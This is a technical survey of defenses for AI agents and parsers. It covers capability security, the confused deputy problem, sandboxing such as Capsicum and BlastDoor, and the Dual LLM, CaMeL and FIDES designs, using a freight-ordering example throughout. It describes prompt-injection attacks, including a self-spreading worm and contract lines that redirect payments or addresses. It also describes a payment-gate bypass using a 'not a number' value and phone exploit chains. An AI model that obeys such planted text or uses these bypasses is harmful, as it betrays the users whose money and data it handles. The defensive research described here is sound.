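The core grammar does not check whether values make sense, so it would also accept an order for −40 crates or one with the word "wet" as its price. A template in the 2025 draft can test whether a value is a number, but doesn't have to. The draft's grammar also has a small ambiguity of the kind LangSec warns about, because the `40` fits both the integer and identifier rules. The Lean version resolves this by reading it as an integer.

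O'Connor lists several checks that dialect templates cannot express. The templates can't add up the lines of an invoice when the number of lines varies. If an order split a shipment into lots of 10, 20 and 10 crates and also stated a total of 40, ordinary application code would have to check that the lots add up to the total. Templates also can't check one field against the contents of another, as a checksum requires, or confirm that a reply belongs to an earlier conversation. The proofs don't cover the code that does these checks, and mistakes there could be expensive.

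The guarantee also does not cover whether both sides mean the same thing by a message. The carrier might take the pickup date as the day its truck leaves the depot, while the buyer means the day it reaches the dock. A dialect can include worked examples, and the receiver can check that its software expands them the same way. This would catch a wrongly copied template, but both sides could expand every example identically and still mean different days.

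### Text fields and prompt injection

O'Connor goes further, saying CBCL addresses the weakness in parsing that underlies prompt injection. Because the syntax separates definitions from content, an agent's parser never confuses instructions with data. O'Connor's example of the problem is ClawWorm, a self-spreading attack that succeeded 64.5% of the time against OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. The attack worked because the language model could not distinguish the owner's instructions from text from other channels.

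The claim is true of the parser, but prompt injection targets the language model that reads the message. The `note` field in the order accepts any sentence. If the receiving agent passes the note to a language model, the model receives the same text it would have received in an e-mail and may follow it, even though the parser has labeled it as a string. Removing the strings would not prevent this, because CBCL identifiers can contain letters and hyphens, so they can spell out a sentence.

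The third rule makes this harder to fix within the language, because every conforming agent must understand `tell`, whose content can be free text, and no dialect may redefine it. A buyer could still decide never to show such text to its model, which would protect against injection better than the grammar does. O'Connor acknowledges that CBCL does not cover what an agent does with a message after parsing it.

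This also weakens O'Connor's comparison with MCP. O'Connor puts MCP in the unrestricted class because its tools may run arbitrary code, but rates CBCL without counting the tools behind it. An MCP message on its own is JSON, which is also deterministic context-free. CBCL has a narrower advantage, which is a way to add vocabulary with proofs that the additions stay within bounds.

### When the model writes the message

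*AI Security is a LangSec Problem* (von Hippel and Miyazono, 2025) examines two ways that programs use messages from language models. With structured outputs, the model fills in a fixed form, usually in JSON, and other code parses it. With tool use, the model writes a command and a server carries it out. Maitai, a company that routes requests to language models, found structured outputs in about 21.2% of its customers' requests and tool calls in 32.7%. Few requests had both.

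In both cases an attacker can get the model to write text that exploits the program that parses it. Von Hippel and Miyazono report that developers usually run these parsers alongside the main application, without isolation, and extend them piecemeal as customers ask for features. They also note that some structured-output systems did not guarantee the promised structure. A database tool that runs any query the model writes is easy to attack. It would be safer if it accepted only a small, predefined part of the query language, as Dejector did twenty years earlier.

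They suggest stricter type checks, proofs about generated code, and isolated environments for tools. One method they cite lets the model write only text that fits a grammar. This guarantees the form of the output but not its content.

Von Hippel and Miyazono also ran what they call an anecdotal survey of five startup founders. Four used structured outputs, and four had security concerns.

### Converting free text into fields

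Few carriers' agents use CBCL, and most will write ordinary sentences. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) lets the other agent write this way and converts its messages before they reach the user's assistant.

Their system has a closed protocol for each kind of task. The protocol lists the permitted fields and gives each one either a set of allowed values or a type, such as a date or a decimal number. It has no field for a general message or request. A language model wrote the protocols from harmless example conversations about travel, real estate and insurance. Each protocol has between 112 and 217 fields.

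A language model first translates each incoming message into the protocol's fields. An ordinary program then checks every field and deletes anything the protocol does not allow. Finally, the program replaces names that could not be listed in advance with labels, so a hotel whose name contains an instruction reaches the assistant as `hotel_3`. When the assistant replies, the program puts the real name back. Using labels removes the text field that CBCL leaves open, but it also prevents the assistant from using anything it knows about a hotel or carrier by name.

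A second firewall reduces the user's own data to what the task needs before it reaches the assistant; for example, a home address might become "the Paris area". The firewall never receives the other agent's messages, so they cannot cause it to reveal more. In the freight trade, it would help protect customer records but not the limit of 1,500 euros, since the buyer's agent needs that number to bargain.

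Abdelnabi and colleagues tested the design on 864 attacks from a benchmark called ConVerse. With GPT-5 as the assistant, averaged over the three areas, attacks on private data succeeded 84.7% of the time without the firewalls and 10.2% with them. For attacks meant to manipulate the assistant's actions, the rate fell from 60.4% to 3.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 kept the highest privacy rate of the models reported across all three areas, at 16.8%, down from 72.9%. Tests with GPT-5 on travel planning show what each firewall contributed:

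| Protection | Successful privacy attacks | Successful manipulation attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 55.3% |
| Data firewall only | 29.3% | 30.8% |
| Message firewall only | 20.7% | 1.1% |
| Both | 7.8% | 3.3% |

The two lowest manipulation rates are within each other's margin of error, so the data firewall probably didn't increase manipulation. Converting messages accounted for nearly all of the reduction in manipulation, but protecting privacy required both firewalls.

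The assistants mostly remained useful with the firewalls. During the privacy attacks on travel planning, GPT-5 completed 96.6% of the required parts of the task without the firewalls and 95.6% with them. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 83.1% to 96.2%, perhaps because it had fewer distractions, but Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 90.5% to 86.7%. The attacks came from a general benchmark and were not designed to get around the firewalls, so a determined attacker might succeed more often.

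Most of the remaining privacy failures involved too much detail, such as an exact sum where a range would have been enough. About three-quarters of the remaining manipulation failures were offers of valid products that the user didn't need, mainly insurance add-ons. The protocol has fields for such offers, and type checks cannot detect that an add-on is unwanted. Abdelnabi and colleagues also exclude false data from their threat model, and they note that a fabricated offer may look more believable once the firewall has removed the pushy language around it.

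The claim that security doesn't depend on the converting model being correct needs qualification. The checking program stops stray text from reaching the assistant, whatever the model does. But it checks only that a value is allowed, not that it matches the original message. If the model turns an offer of 1,450 euros into a price of 1,250, the program passes it on because 1,250 is a valid price.

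The LangSec rule is to reject an invalid message as a whole instead of repairing it, and deleting the parts that don't fit is also a form of repair. Little is lost when a sales pitch is deleted from a chat about hotels, but a freight contract may have a clause that makes the buyer pay for the driver's waiting time. If the protocol has no field for that charge, the assistant never receives the clause, and a buyer who signs the original document still owes the money.

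## Capabilities, or authority handed over with each request

Checking the fields of a message limits what a carrier can tell the buyer's agent, but it doesn't limit what the agent can do afterwards. If the agent can pay any account, an order with a valid price but the wrong account number still sends the money to the wrong place. Capability security limits what the agent can do by requiring each request to include the permission it relies on. The agent can then pay an account only if someone has given it a capability for that account.

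Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn introduced capabilities in 1966, in a design for computers that many people used at once. The system kept a list of capabilities for each running computation. Each capability pointed to one object, such as a segment of memory, and specified what the computation could do with it, such as read it but not write to it. A program used an object by giving the position of its capability in the list, so it could not refer to an object that had no capability there.

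The later object-capability model treats a program as a set of objects, each combining data with the code that acts on it. An object can affect another only by sending it a message, and to send one it must hold a capability, which is a reference to the other object.

An object can get a reference in four ways. Suppose the buyer's warehouse program has a reference to the dock gate when the system starts (initial conditions). For each load, the program creates a new object and receives the only reference to it (creation). It can give the new object some of its own references, such as the one to the gate (endowment). Because it holds references to both load 4471 and the carrier's agent, it can also send the agent a reference to the load (introduction). An object can't get a reference by guessing the load's number.

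### Access lists and ambient authority

Common file systems, including those of Unix and Windows NT, instead give each file an access list of the users who may read or change it. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) describes a popular way to compare the two approaches, using a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each resource. An access list is one column of the table, and a program's capabilities are one row, so both seem to store the same information. Miller and colleagues call this the equivalence myth, because the table leaves out how permissions change and how a program refers to the resource it wants.

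With access lists, any program can name a resource, and the system separately checks whose account the program is running under. A program can refer to a resource by capability only if it has the right to use that resource.

Authority is ambient if a program uses it without selecting it. Miller and colleagues compare ambient authority to a door that has no key and opens by itself for the right people. When a Unix program opens a file, it presents no credential, and the request succeeds or fails. A buyer's agent that runs under its owner's account therefore has all the owner's permissions in every conversation, even while it is reading a stranger's contract.

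This makes it hard to follow the rule of least authority, which gives each component only the permissions its current task needs. Miller and colleagues knew of no access-list system that gave each running copy of a program its own permissions, whereas every capability system did. A buyer dealing with twenty carriers could use a capability system to run twenty copies of its agent, each with access to only one carrier's quotes.

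### The confused deputy

Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates source code into a form the computer can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output.

Tymshare's engineers wanted statistics on which language features people used, so they made the compiler record them in a file called STAT in its own directory, SYSX. To let the compiler write to STAT, they gave it a license to write to any file in SYSX. That directory also contained the billing records, in a file called BILL.

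A customer learned the name of the billing file, BILL, and gave it to the compiler as the file for the debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL, and the operating system allowed it because the compiler had a license for SYSX. The debugging output then overwrote the bills, although the customer had no permission to write to BILL. Nobody had changed the code that wrote the debugging output, and it had been correct until the compiler received its license.

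Hardy considers several repairs. The compiler could refuse to write to any file in SYSX, but some customers had a legitimate reason to do so. It could refuse BILL by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler choose between its own authority and the customer's. Some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the rule for opening a file grew to contain fourteen "ands" and "ors".

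In a capability system, the compiler would hold a capability for STAT and nothing else in SYSX. The customer would pass the compiler a capability for the debugging file instead of its name. A customer who may not write to BILL has no such capability for BILL to pass, so the attack fails without any check in the compiler. Hardy adds that capability systems usually turned out smaller than comparable access-list systems, though he worked for a company that developed a capability system.

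The buyer's agent is in the same position as the compiler when the contract includes an instruction to pay an account the buyer did not approve. If the agent holds only a capability to pay the approved account, it cannot pay the other one, because an account number written in the contract gives it no authority to pay.

### One load, collected once

The warehouse program can release any load at any time, which is far more power than a carrier needs. The program can instead create a pickup object that accepts only one message, a request to release load 4471, and stops working after the first release. The carrier gets a reference to the pickup object and to nothing else in the warehouse. Making a weaker capability from a stronger one is called attenuation.

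Suppose the carrier hires a subcontractor. It can delegate the job by passing on its reference, and nobody has to add the subcontractor to a list of warehouse users. It can also attenuate the capability again by wrapping the pickup object in another object that works only until 6 p.m., and passing on a reference to that instead. The subcontractor can't remove the time limit because it never gets a reference to the pickup object.

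The buyer may later learn that the carrier has no truck and want to revoke its access. To be able to do so, the buyer must have given the carrier a forwarder, an object that passes messages on to the pickup object, and kept a switch that stops the forwarding. Once the buyer uses the switch, the forwarder stops working for the carrier and everyone the carrier has passed it to.

The buyer knows the worst case before it sends anything, because the pickup object can release only load 4471, and only once, whatever the carrier writes in its messages. The carrier can still steal the 40 crates, and revoking its access afterwards doesn't bring them back.

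### Three objections

Miller and colleagues argue that an object can pass a capability only to objects it already holds a reference to. The carrier, for example, can pass the pickup object to a subcontractor only if it already holds a reference to the subcontractor. If no references connect a group of objects to anything outside it, in either direction, no capability can leave the group, whatever code the objects run. Miller and colleagues were responding to critics who had argued for decades that nobody could control the delegation of capabilities, revoke access or confine a program that held them. KeyKOS, the operating system that Hardy's company developed, confined programs in practice.

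In 1984, W. E. Boebert made the best-known argument that capability systems cannot enforce confinement. He described a system with secret and public memory, in which a secret program may read public memory but not write to it. A public program stores its capability to write to public memory in that memory. The secret program reads the capability and uses it to copy secrets into public memory. Miller and colleagues point out that this works only if programs can store capabilities wherever they can store data. Most capability systems separate the two, so permission to read data from a place does not include permission to take capabilities from it.

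Miller and colleagues concede that nobody can take back a capability itself. After revocation, the carrier keeps its reference to the forwarder, but the forwarder no longer passes messages on. The technique dates from 1974. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro attribute the supposed proofs of impossibility to analyses that considered only the arrangement of access rights. Such analyses ignore how the objects in between handle messages. The pickup object, for example, does not release a load twice.

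Gutmann (2015) objected, in an e-mail thread titled *Capability Myths Demolished*, that one can demolish all sorts of myths by choosing examples carefully and proposing solutions that don't have to work in practice. The existence of KeyKOS partly answers this objection, but the 2003 paper has no measurements of whether programmers make fewer mistakes with capabilities.

The answer on confinement also requires a system that can tell capabilities from data, and between two companies on the internet everything travels as data. The warehouse would have to send the carrier something like a signed certificate or a long secret number, and the carrier could copy either one to anybody. Miller and colleagues accept that the objection holds for capabilities that work like copyable keys, and they include SPKI, a system of signed certificates, in this group. The warehouse enforces the limit on the load,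 so it would still release load 4471 only once however many copies exist, but the buyer can't control who collects it.

Capabilities also don't prevent every confused deputy attack. Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016), in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, gave what they believe is the first formal definition of a program that is free of such attacks. A program qualifies if, for each sensitive place in memory, either the attacker can't affect the final value or the attacker could have written that value there directly. They proved that capabilities do not guarantee this. Capabilities stop attacks like the one on BILL, in which the attacker tells the deputy where to write, but not attacks in which the deputy writes to the right place and the attacker chooses the value. For example, the buyer's agent might hold a capability to change the delivery address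 of load 4471 and copy the new address from a carrier's message.

Rajani and colleagues proved that capabilities alone prevent every confused-deputy attack only under the restriction that trusted code never holds a capability to write to a sensitive place. They say this restriction makes the language useless for almost all practical purposes. They propose instead recording who has influenced each value and blocking writes to sensitive places when an outsider has influenced the value. In their small model language, this prevents every confused-deputy attack but requires more checking while the program runs.

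### Granting a tool and authorizing one use of it

Language-model agents usually receive their permissions as a set of tools. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) separates the decision to give an agent a tool from the decision to allow a particular call, with its amount and destination. The "capability gate" of the title is only a menu of tools, so it has little to do with capabilities in Hardy's sense. Checking the types of a call's values isn't enough to decide whether to allow it, because an attacker's account number is as well formed as the carrier's. If the software runs every well-formed payment that the model requests, the model picks the account and the software supplies the buyer's credentials, just as the customer picked BILL and the compiler supplied its license.

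Mellafe Zuvic audited the public code of three agent toolkits: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's Agent Toolkit. All three let developers choose which tools to expose, but by default none checked the values in each call against a policy before running it. Developers could add such a check themselves. In a demonstration with a simulated merchant, LangChain's default code ran a scripted call that replaced the merchant's payout account with an attacker's. The audit covered particular versions and did not include any checks Stripe may make on its own servers.

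The proposed remedy, ScopeGate, is an ordinary program between the model and its tools. It blocks a call unless the tool is on a list of allowed tools, the restricted fields contain approved values, and any payment is below a ceiling. Some calls also need a key that prevents repeats. The operator sets these rules, and the model's output must not influence them, because an injection could otherwise change the rules as well as the call. The ceiling works like the payment service's limit of 1,500 euros for a shipment.

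ScopeGate refused all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it. In 40 rounds, it also refused 29 unauthorized calls from an attacking model that was told the reason for each refusal. An earlier version had let a payment through when the attack gave the amount as "not a number", a special value for which comparisons with the payment ceiling are always false. The current version accepts only a finite number within the permitted range. In a separate test, ScopeGate allowed all ten harmless calls, but ten are too few to show how often it would block real work.

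### TACIT and the Classified wrapper

A gate that checks each call separately can miss a leak that takes two permitted calls. For example, the buyer's agent may read rival carriers' quotes and may message a carrier, but it should not send the carrier those quotes. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a system called TACIT. The agent uses its tools by writing short programs in Scala, and a compiler checks each program before it runs.

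The version of Scala that TACIT uses records in a function's type which capabilities the function can use. If a function sends a message to the carrier, its type mentions the carrier capability. A function whose type mentions no capabilities is pure, which means that it can't write to a file, contact anyone or have any other side effect. Sensitive data arrives in a wrapper called `Classified`. The agent's code can work on the contents only through an operation called `map`, which accepts only pure functions and wraps their results again. In the freight example, the code might look like this:

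```
val quotes = readClassified("rival-quotes.txt")
quotes.map(q => q.length)         // accepted, result stays wrapped
quotes.map(q => carrier.send(q))  // rejected, function uses carrier
```

If the agent prints a wrapped value, the language model receives a row of asterisks, and the user gets the real content through a separate channel. To summarize a secret document, the agent's code can send it to a second, trusted language model, whose answer also comes back wrapped. For ordinary files, the agent's code receives a capability for one folder that lasts for one block of code, and the compiler rejects any program that would keep the capability longer.

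This would protect rival quotes better than it would protect the buyer's limit of 1,500 euros. Any counteroffer the agent calculated from a wrapped limit would also be wrapped, so the agent couldn't send it to the carrier.

TACIT treats the main language model as a possible attacker, along with the code it writes and everything it reads. The trusted base consists of the Scala compiler, TACIT's library of capabilities, the software that runs the checked programs, and the second model. The reusable part of the library is only about 1,000 lines, but the compiler is large. Its tracking of capabilities is still experimental. Machine-checked proofs cover the underlying type system, but nobody has yet proved that the restricted form of Scala given to agents is as safe as it is meant to be.

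Odersky and colleagues ran 131 trials for each of two models, with and without the wrapper. In 120 of them, they paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with 10 injections. In the other 11, the user directly asked for secrets or tried to trick the agent into revealing them. With the wrapper, neither model leaked anything. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in two trials and MiniMax M2.5 in eleven. Only three of these leaks, all by MiniMax, came from injections. The injections were therefore a weak test, and the case for TACIT depends much more on the compiler's rules than on the trials.

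The wrapper did not reduce the share of ordinary tasks the models completed. Sonnet completed 99.2% with the wrapper and 83.3% without it, partly because Sonnet ran out of time or turns more often without the wrapper. MiniMax completed 90.0% with the wrapper and 88.3% without it.

Odersky and colleagues also tested whether agents perform worse when they write Scala. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, three models scored between 0.8 and 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 software repairs, MiniMax solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without it. In the customer-service tests, the compiler rejected at most 7.9% of any model's programs, which the model then had to retry.

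The results on AgentDojo, a standard set of injection tests, were more mixed. Two models faced 963 attacks each, and only one attack succeeded, when an agent quoted a hotel review that recommended a different hotel. But one of the models, o4-mini-high, completed 52.9% of the office tasks, compared with 81.4% under CaMeL, a system that tracks where each piece of data came from.

TACIT is not designed to prevent wrong answers or leaks through timing. If the agent's code starts another program, the compiler can't check what that program does, so Odersky and colleagues recommend allowing only a few specific commands. An agent with a capability to pay any account could still pay the wrong one.

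### Separate permissions and single-use tokens

Agents working on the same job don't all need the same permissions. In *Authority Is Not a String*, Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) give the example of a software repair in which one agent runs the tests and another edits the code. An attacker has planted an instruction in the test output to change a security key in the source code. A policy shared by both agents has to allow changes to the source code, because the repair requires them. The paper's system, CapScope, gives that permission only to the editing agent, so the agent that reads the planted instruction can't carry it out.

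Bouras and colleagues compared four arrangements in 300 runs, 75 for each:

| Permissions | Runs in which the attack succeeded | Repairs completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 | 72 | 145 seconds |
| One fixed policy for all tasks | 46 | 70 | 140 seconds |
| One policy per task, shared by all agents | 33 | 68 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope, separate for each agent | 3 | 68 | 316 seconds |

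Under CapScope, the model still tried to carry out the planted instruction in 34 of the 75 runs, so the protection came from blocking its calls, not from better judgment. Agents often repeated a blocked call, which probably explains some of the extra time. The test used only five small repairs and one model, but the gap between 33 and 3 is too large to be chance. Bouras and colleagues note that CapScope is not an object-capability system. The model still refers to files by name, and the software looks up each agent's permissions in a table. CapScope also can't stop an agent from misusing a permission it has.

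*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) comes closer to a capability for collecting one load once. Each approved call receives a signed token for one action on one resource, with an expiry time and a limit on uses. In an example policy for a bank, a token allows one payment within 30 seconds. An agent can delegate its token to a sub-agent, but the new token can't last longer or allow more uses than the original, and each delegation reduces the number of further delegations allowed. A token works only for the agent and session it names, so no one else can use a copy.

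AgentCap also addresses the attack that Rajani and colleagues showed capabilities alone can't stop. The policy can mark a field as sensitive, such as a payment's recipient, and AgentCap then rejects any value for that field that comes only from untrusted text. The agent can still pay someone new at the user's request, but not someone named only in a line hidden in a contract.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap against 949 attacks from AgentDojo. The attack success rate fell from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. Without attacks, task completion fell by 3.1 and 7.2 percentage points. On InjecAgent, another set of injection tests, the attack success rates fell from 23.2% to 8.6% and from 12.0% to zero, and task completion fell by as much as 11.7 points. Some of the attacks that still succeeded used fields that the policies had failed to restrict or label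 as untrusted.

These figures come from single runs. The researchers wrote each AgentDojo policy after reading the task descriptions, though they did not tailor the policies to the attacks. A business can't read all its tasks in advance, so its policies would probably block more legitimate work or leave more gaps.

*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) extends the restriction to every field of a request. In its system, IntentCap, the user's instructions determine the destination, while a document the agent reads may supply only content, such as the text of a report. Each permission expires after its first use. IntentCap wrongly accepted none of 3,746 security-sensitive events replayed from existing benchmarks, but Zheng and colleagues have not yet tested it against live attacks.

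A warehouse that sends a pickup token to a carrier needs delegation between agents run by different companies. AgentCap supports delegation only within a single session and under one operator's policy. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave secure delegation between independently run agents to future work.

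## Processing untrusted input in a confined component

A token for one payment to one account limits what the buyer's agent can do after reading the carrier's contract, but some program still has to open the file. If that program also holds the bank login, an attacker who takes it over can reach the bank account. Privilege separation splits the job between two programs. One, a confined component with no valuable permissions, reads the file and passes on a restricted result, such as a price and a date. The other has the permissions but works only from that result.

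An attacker who takes over the reader controls a program that can't reach the bank, the customer list or the internet, but can still make it return any price and date that the format allows. Even if nobody breaks out of the confined component, the buyer's safety depends on how much harm an allowed result can do and on whether every risky file goes through the reader.

### Capsicum

The operating system has to enforce the separation, because an attacker who controls a program can ignore any rules written into it. Capsicum, which Watson, Anderson and colleagues presented in 2010, adds capabilities to FreeBSD, a Unix-like operating system. *A Taste of Capsicum*, a later version of their paper, explains that Capsicum builds on file descriptors, the numbers Unix programs use to refer to open files and connections. A file descriptor already resembles a capability, since a program can't forge one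 but can pass one to another program. However, its rights are broad, and even a read-only descriptor lets a program change some of the file's settings. Capsicum wraps the descriptor in a capability that grants only chosen rights from a list of about 60. A program can remove rights from such a capability but can't add any.

A program confines itself by entering capability mode. From then on it can't open a file by its full path, and it can use only the resources it already holds or receives from another program. Neither it nor any program it starts can leave this mode. A contract reader could open the contract, enter capability mode, and only then interpret what the carrier wrote.

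The programmer still has to decide which access rights the confined program keeps. Watson and colleagues confined tcpdump, a tool for displaying network traffic with a long history of security flaws, by changing about ten lines. They inspected the result and found that the program could still read what the user typed, so they restricted the descriptor for that input too. Separating the risky part of gzip, a compression program, added 409 lines, or 16%, to its code. They initially forgot to pass the compression level to the confined component, so it used the wrong method and the new version seemed faster than the old one.

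Decompressing an empty file took an extra 2.4 milliseconds, and the overhead for 512-kilobyte files was below 5%. Watson and colleagues consider the programming work the biggest problem with this approach.

"Capsicum: Practical Capabilities for UNIX" also compares the methods Chromium used to confine the code that displays web pages. The Windows version at the time needed about 22,000 lines of code for this, and the confined component could still connect to any server on the internet. It may have been unable to read most of the user's files, but it could send out whatever it did read. Using Capsicum took about 100 lines, partly because Chromium's developers had already split the browser into separate processes.

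### BlastDoor and the inputs that bypassed it

Phones process messages from strangers before their owners look at them. In iOS 14, Apple moved almost all the parsing of iMessages into a confined component called BlastDoor. Groß (2021), of Google's security team Project Zero, spent about a week reverse-engineering it and found that it can't make outgoing network connections or use device drivers, and has almost no access to files. BlastDoor turns each message into a record with typed fields, such as the time, the text and whether the sender wants a delivery receipt.

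Apple wrote most of BlastDoor in Swift, a programming language that prevents most memory errors, although older code in other languages still processes some formats. To limit repeated attempts, the phone doubles the wait before restarting BlastDoor after each crash, up to an apparent maximum of 20 minutes. Groß estimated that an attack relying on repeated crashes would now take between several hours and half a day, instead of a few minutes.

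FORCEDENTRY, the attack that built a computer out of image-decoding operations, succeeded despite BlastDoor. Beer and Groß (2021) found that some image decoding still happened outside BlastDoor, in a process without its strict limits. Apple wanted animated GIFs to loop endlessly, and the code that prepared them ran in that process before the phone displayed the message. In iOS 15, Apple moved all GIF decoding for incoming messages into BlastDoor.

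New features can expose more code to untrusted input. Google Messages transcribes incoming audio on Android phones before the user opens the message, and Project Zero (2026) built a demonstration attack on the Pixel 9 that started from this automatic decoding. The phone made every installed audio decoder available, including one from Dolby for formats that ordinary messages almost never use. Project Zero recommended removing rarely used decoders from this path and warned that AI features could greatly increase the amount of code that strangers can reach without any action by the user.

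Android confined the Dolby decoder, but the Pixel 9 lacked a filter, present on other Android phones, that limits requests to the operating system. Exploiting the decoder took eight person-weeks, and Project Zero estimated that the filter would have added at least one person-month of work. A basic exploit for a second flaw, in a device driver, took three weeks. The two flaws were enough to take control of the phone's kernel.

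Google initially rated both flaws as moderate. It gave the decoder flaw a lower rating because the decoder was in a confined component, and the driver flaw a lower rating because an attacker would first need to control another component, such as the decoder. Each flaw therefore seemed less urgent because of a protection that the other flaw removed. The first Android phone received a fix for the decoder 139 days after Project Zero reported the flaw to Dolby, and the Pixel received it 54 days later. Project Zero advises treating all external software as already compromised and building the other defenses accordingly. It also wants phone makers to check regularly that their confinement still works.

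### Two language models

Privilege separation can also limit the damage from prompt injection. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an AI assistant's work between two models. The privileged model receives the user's requests and can use tools, while the quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, carries out the privileged model's commands and keeps the untrusted text away from that model.

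Suppose the buyer asks for a summary of the carrier's contract. The privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch the contract, and the controller stores it as `$VAR1`. The privileged model then requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller gives the contract to the quarantined model, stores the answer as `$VAR2`, and reports that the summary is ready. The privileged model, which has received none of the contract's text, then sends the controller a command to display `$VAR2` to the user.

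As the only exception, Willison allowed the quarantined model to choose from a fixed set of categories, because the controller can check that the answer is one of them before passing it on.

He also called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model removes the protection. The user still reads text that an attacker may have influenced, and that text could persuade them to copy private data into a malicious website.

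As with BlastDoor, the separation protects only against inputs that go through it. *L3M* (2026) describes software for running agents and presents a quarantined reader as one of several ways to divide work between them. Developers can build this reader from L3M's permissions and messages, but L3M does not require them to.

### CaMeL

Willison's design also lets an attacker tamper with the data that a plan uses. Suppose the buyer says, "Send our signed order to the address in the contract." The privileged model correctly plans to find the address and send the order. But the quarantined model supplies the address, and a line hidden in the contract could make it return the attacker's address instead. The order would then go to the wrong person even though the attacker didn't change the plan.

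Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out this gap in 2025 and proposed a system called CaMeL to close it. As Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains, the privileged model first turns the request into a program in a restricted form of Python. For the freight order, the program might look like this:

```
contract = get_latest_contract("carrier")
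address = ask_quarantined_model(
    "Find the address for orders", contract,
    type=EmailAddress)
send_email(to=address, body=signed_order)
```

CaMeL then handles the request in these steps:

1. The privileged model writes the program from the user's request alone, before any model reads the contract. Text in the contract therefore can't add a step to the plan.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
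3. When the program needs something from the contract, the quarantined model reads it and returns a value of the requested type, here an e-mail address.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. The address came from the contract, so it counts as untrusted too.
5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks a policy. The policy might allow e-mail to known addresses and require the user's approval for any other.

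If the attacker substitutes a new address, the plan still runs, but the interpreter stops before sending and prompts the buyer for approval. The quarantined model's task is easier than the privileged model's, so it could be a small model on the buyer's own computer. The company that provides the privileged model would then never receive the contract.

CaMeL's labels describe pieces of data, and a separate policy uses these descriptions to decide whether to allow an action. CaMeL calls the labels "capabilities", but unlike the capabilities in Capsicum or TACIT, they don't grant access to resources.

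Debenedetti and colleagues say that CaMeL effectively solves the AgentDojo tests but doesn't fully solve prompt injection. Someone has to write and maintain the policies. If the system asks for approval too often, users may start approving everything without thinking, including the attacker's address.

Fixing the plan in advance also makes it harder to respond to surprises. *Twin Agent* (2026) notes that such designs are less suitable for long tasks such as software engineering, where an agent must keep checking results and changing its approach. A freight buyer would have the same problem if the carrier replied that it could move only 30 of the 40 crates and the program had no step for that case.

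### Labels without a fixed plan

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the agent choose each step after the previous one is done. FIDES gives every piece of data an integrity label, which shows whether the data is trusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read it.

When the agent combines data, FIDES labels the result untrusted if any of the sources is untrusted, and readable only by people who may read all the sources. Suppose only the buyer and carrier A may read A's quote, and only the buyer and carrier B may read B's. Only the buyer may then read a comparison of the two, so a policy can stop the agent from sending it to either carrier.

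The labels also apply to the agent's own conversation. Once a model has read an untrusted contract, FIDES treats everything the model does next as possibly influenced by the carrier, and a policy can block the model from making payments. To avoid this, FIDES stores untrusted data in variables, as Willison proposed, and leaves trusted data visible to the model. If the model needs information from a hidden contract, it can query a quarantined model and restrict the answer to yes or no, or to an item from a list. FIDES includes the answer's type in the label, so a policy can accept a yes or no from an untrusted contract and still reject a sentence from it.

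These rules cover only the direct movement of data. If the agent replies to carrier A only when B's quote is higher, A can infer from a reply that B's quote is higher, even if the message never mentions B. Costa and colleagues chose not to block such leaks, because doing so would essentially prevent an agent from sending anything public after it had read anything secret.

There are many variations on these designs. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025) works through ten types of agent and argues that such designs can give meaningful protection without restricting the agent too much, but it has no experiments. Costa and colleagues did measure the cost, using AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings. The table gives the share that GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking:

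| Setting | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Workplace chat | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

With GPT-4o, the unprotected agent completed 84% of tasks, averaged over the four settings, while FIDES completed 50%. Costa and colleagues call the overall loss modest, which is hard to accept for GPT-4o. FIDES did better with o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. In the travel tasks, for example, it completed 68% with o1, compared with 41% with GPT-4o. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes with the variables.

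A better model can't complete a task that the policy forbids, though. Many of the failed banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example by scheduling a payment. Reading the file made the conversation untrusted, so the policy blocked the payment. A genuine bill and an attacker's get the same label, because both are in untrusted files.

Attackers succeeded 152 times against the unprotected agent and never against FIDES with its policy checks on. With the checks off, they succeeded 21 times, because the model could still read the hidden text and act on it. Costa and colleagues had removed cases that they thought AgentDojo had misjudged, including some in which an attack changed the text of an answer but not the agent's actions. The count of zero therefore does not show that every summary the user received was free of tampering.

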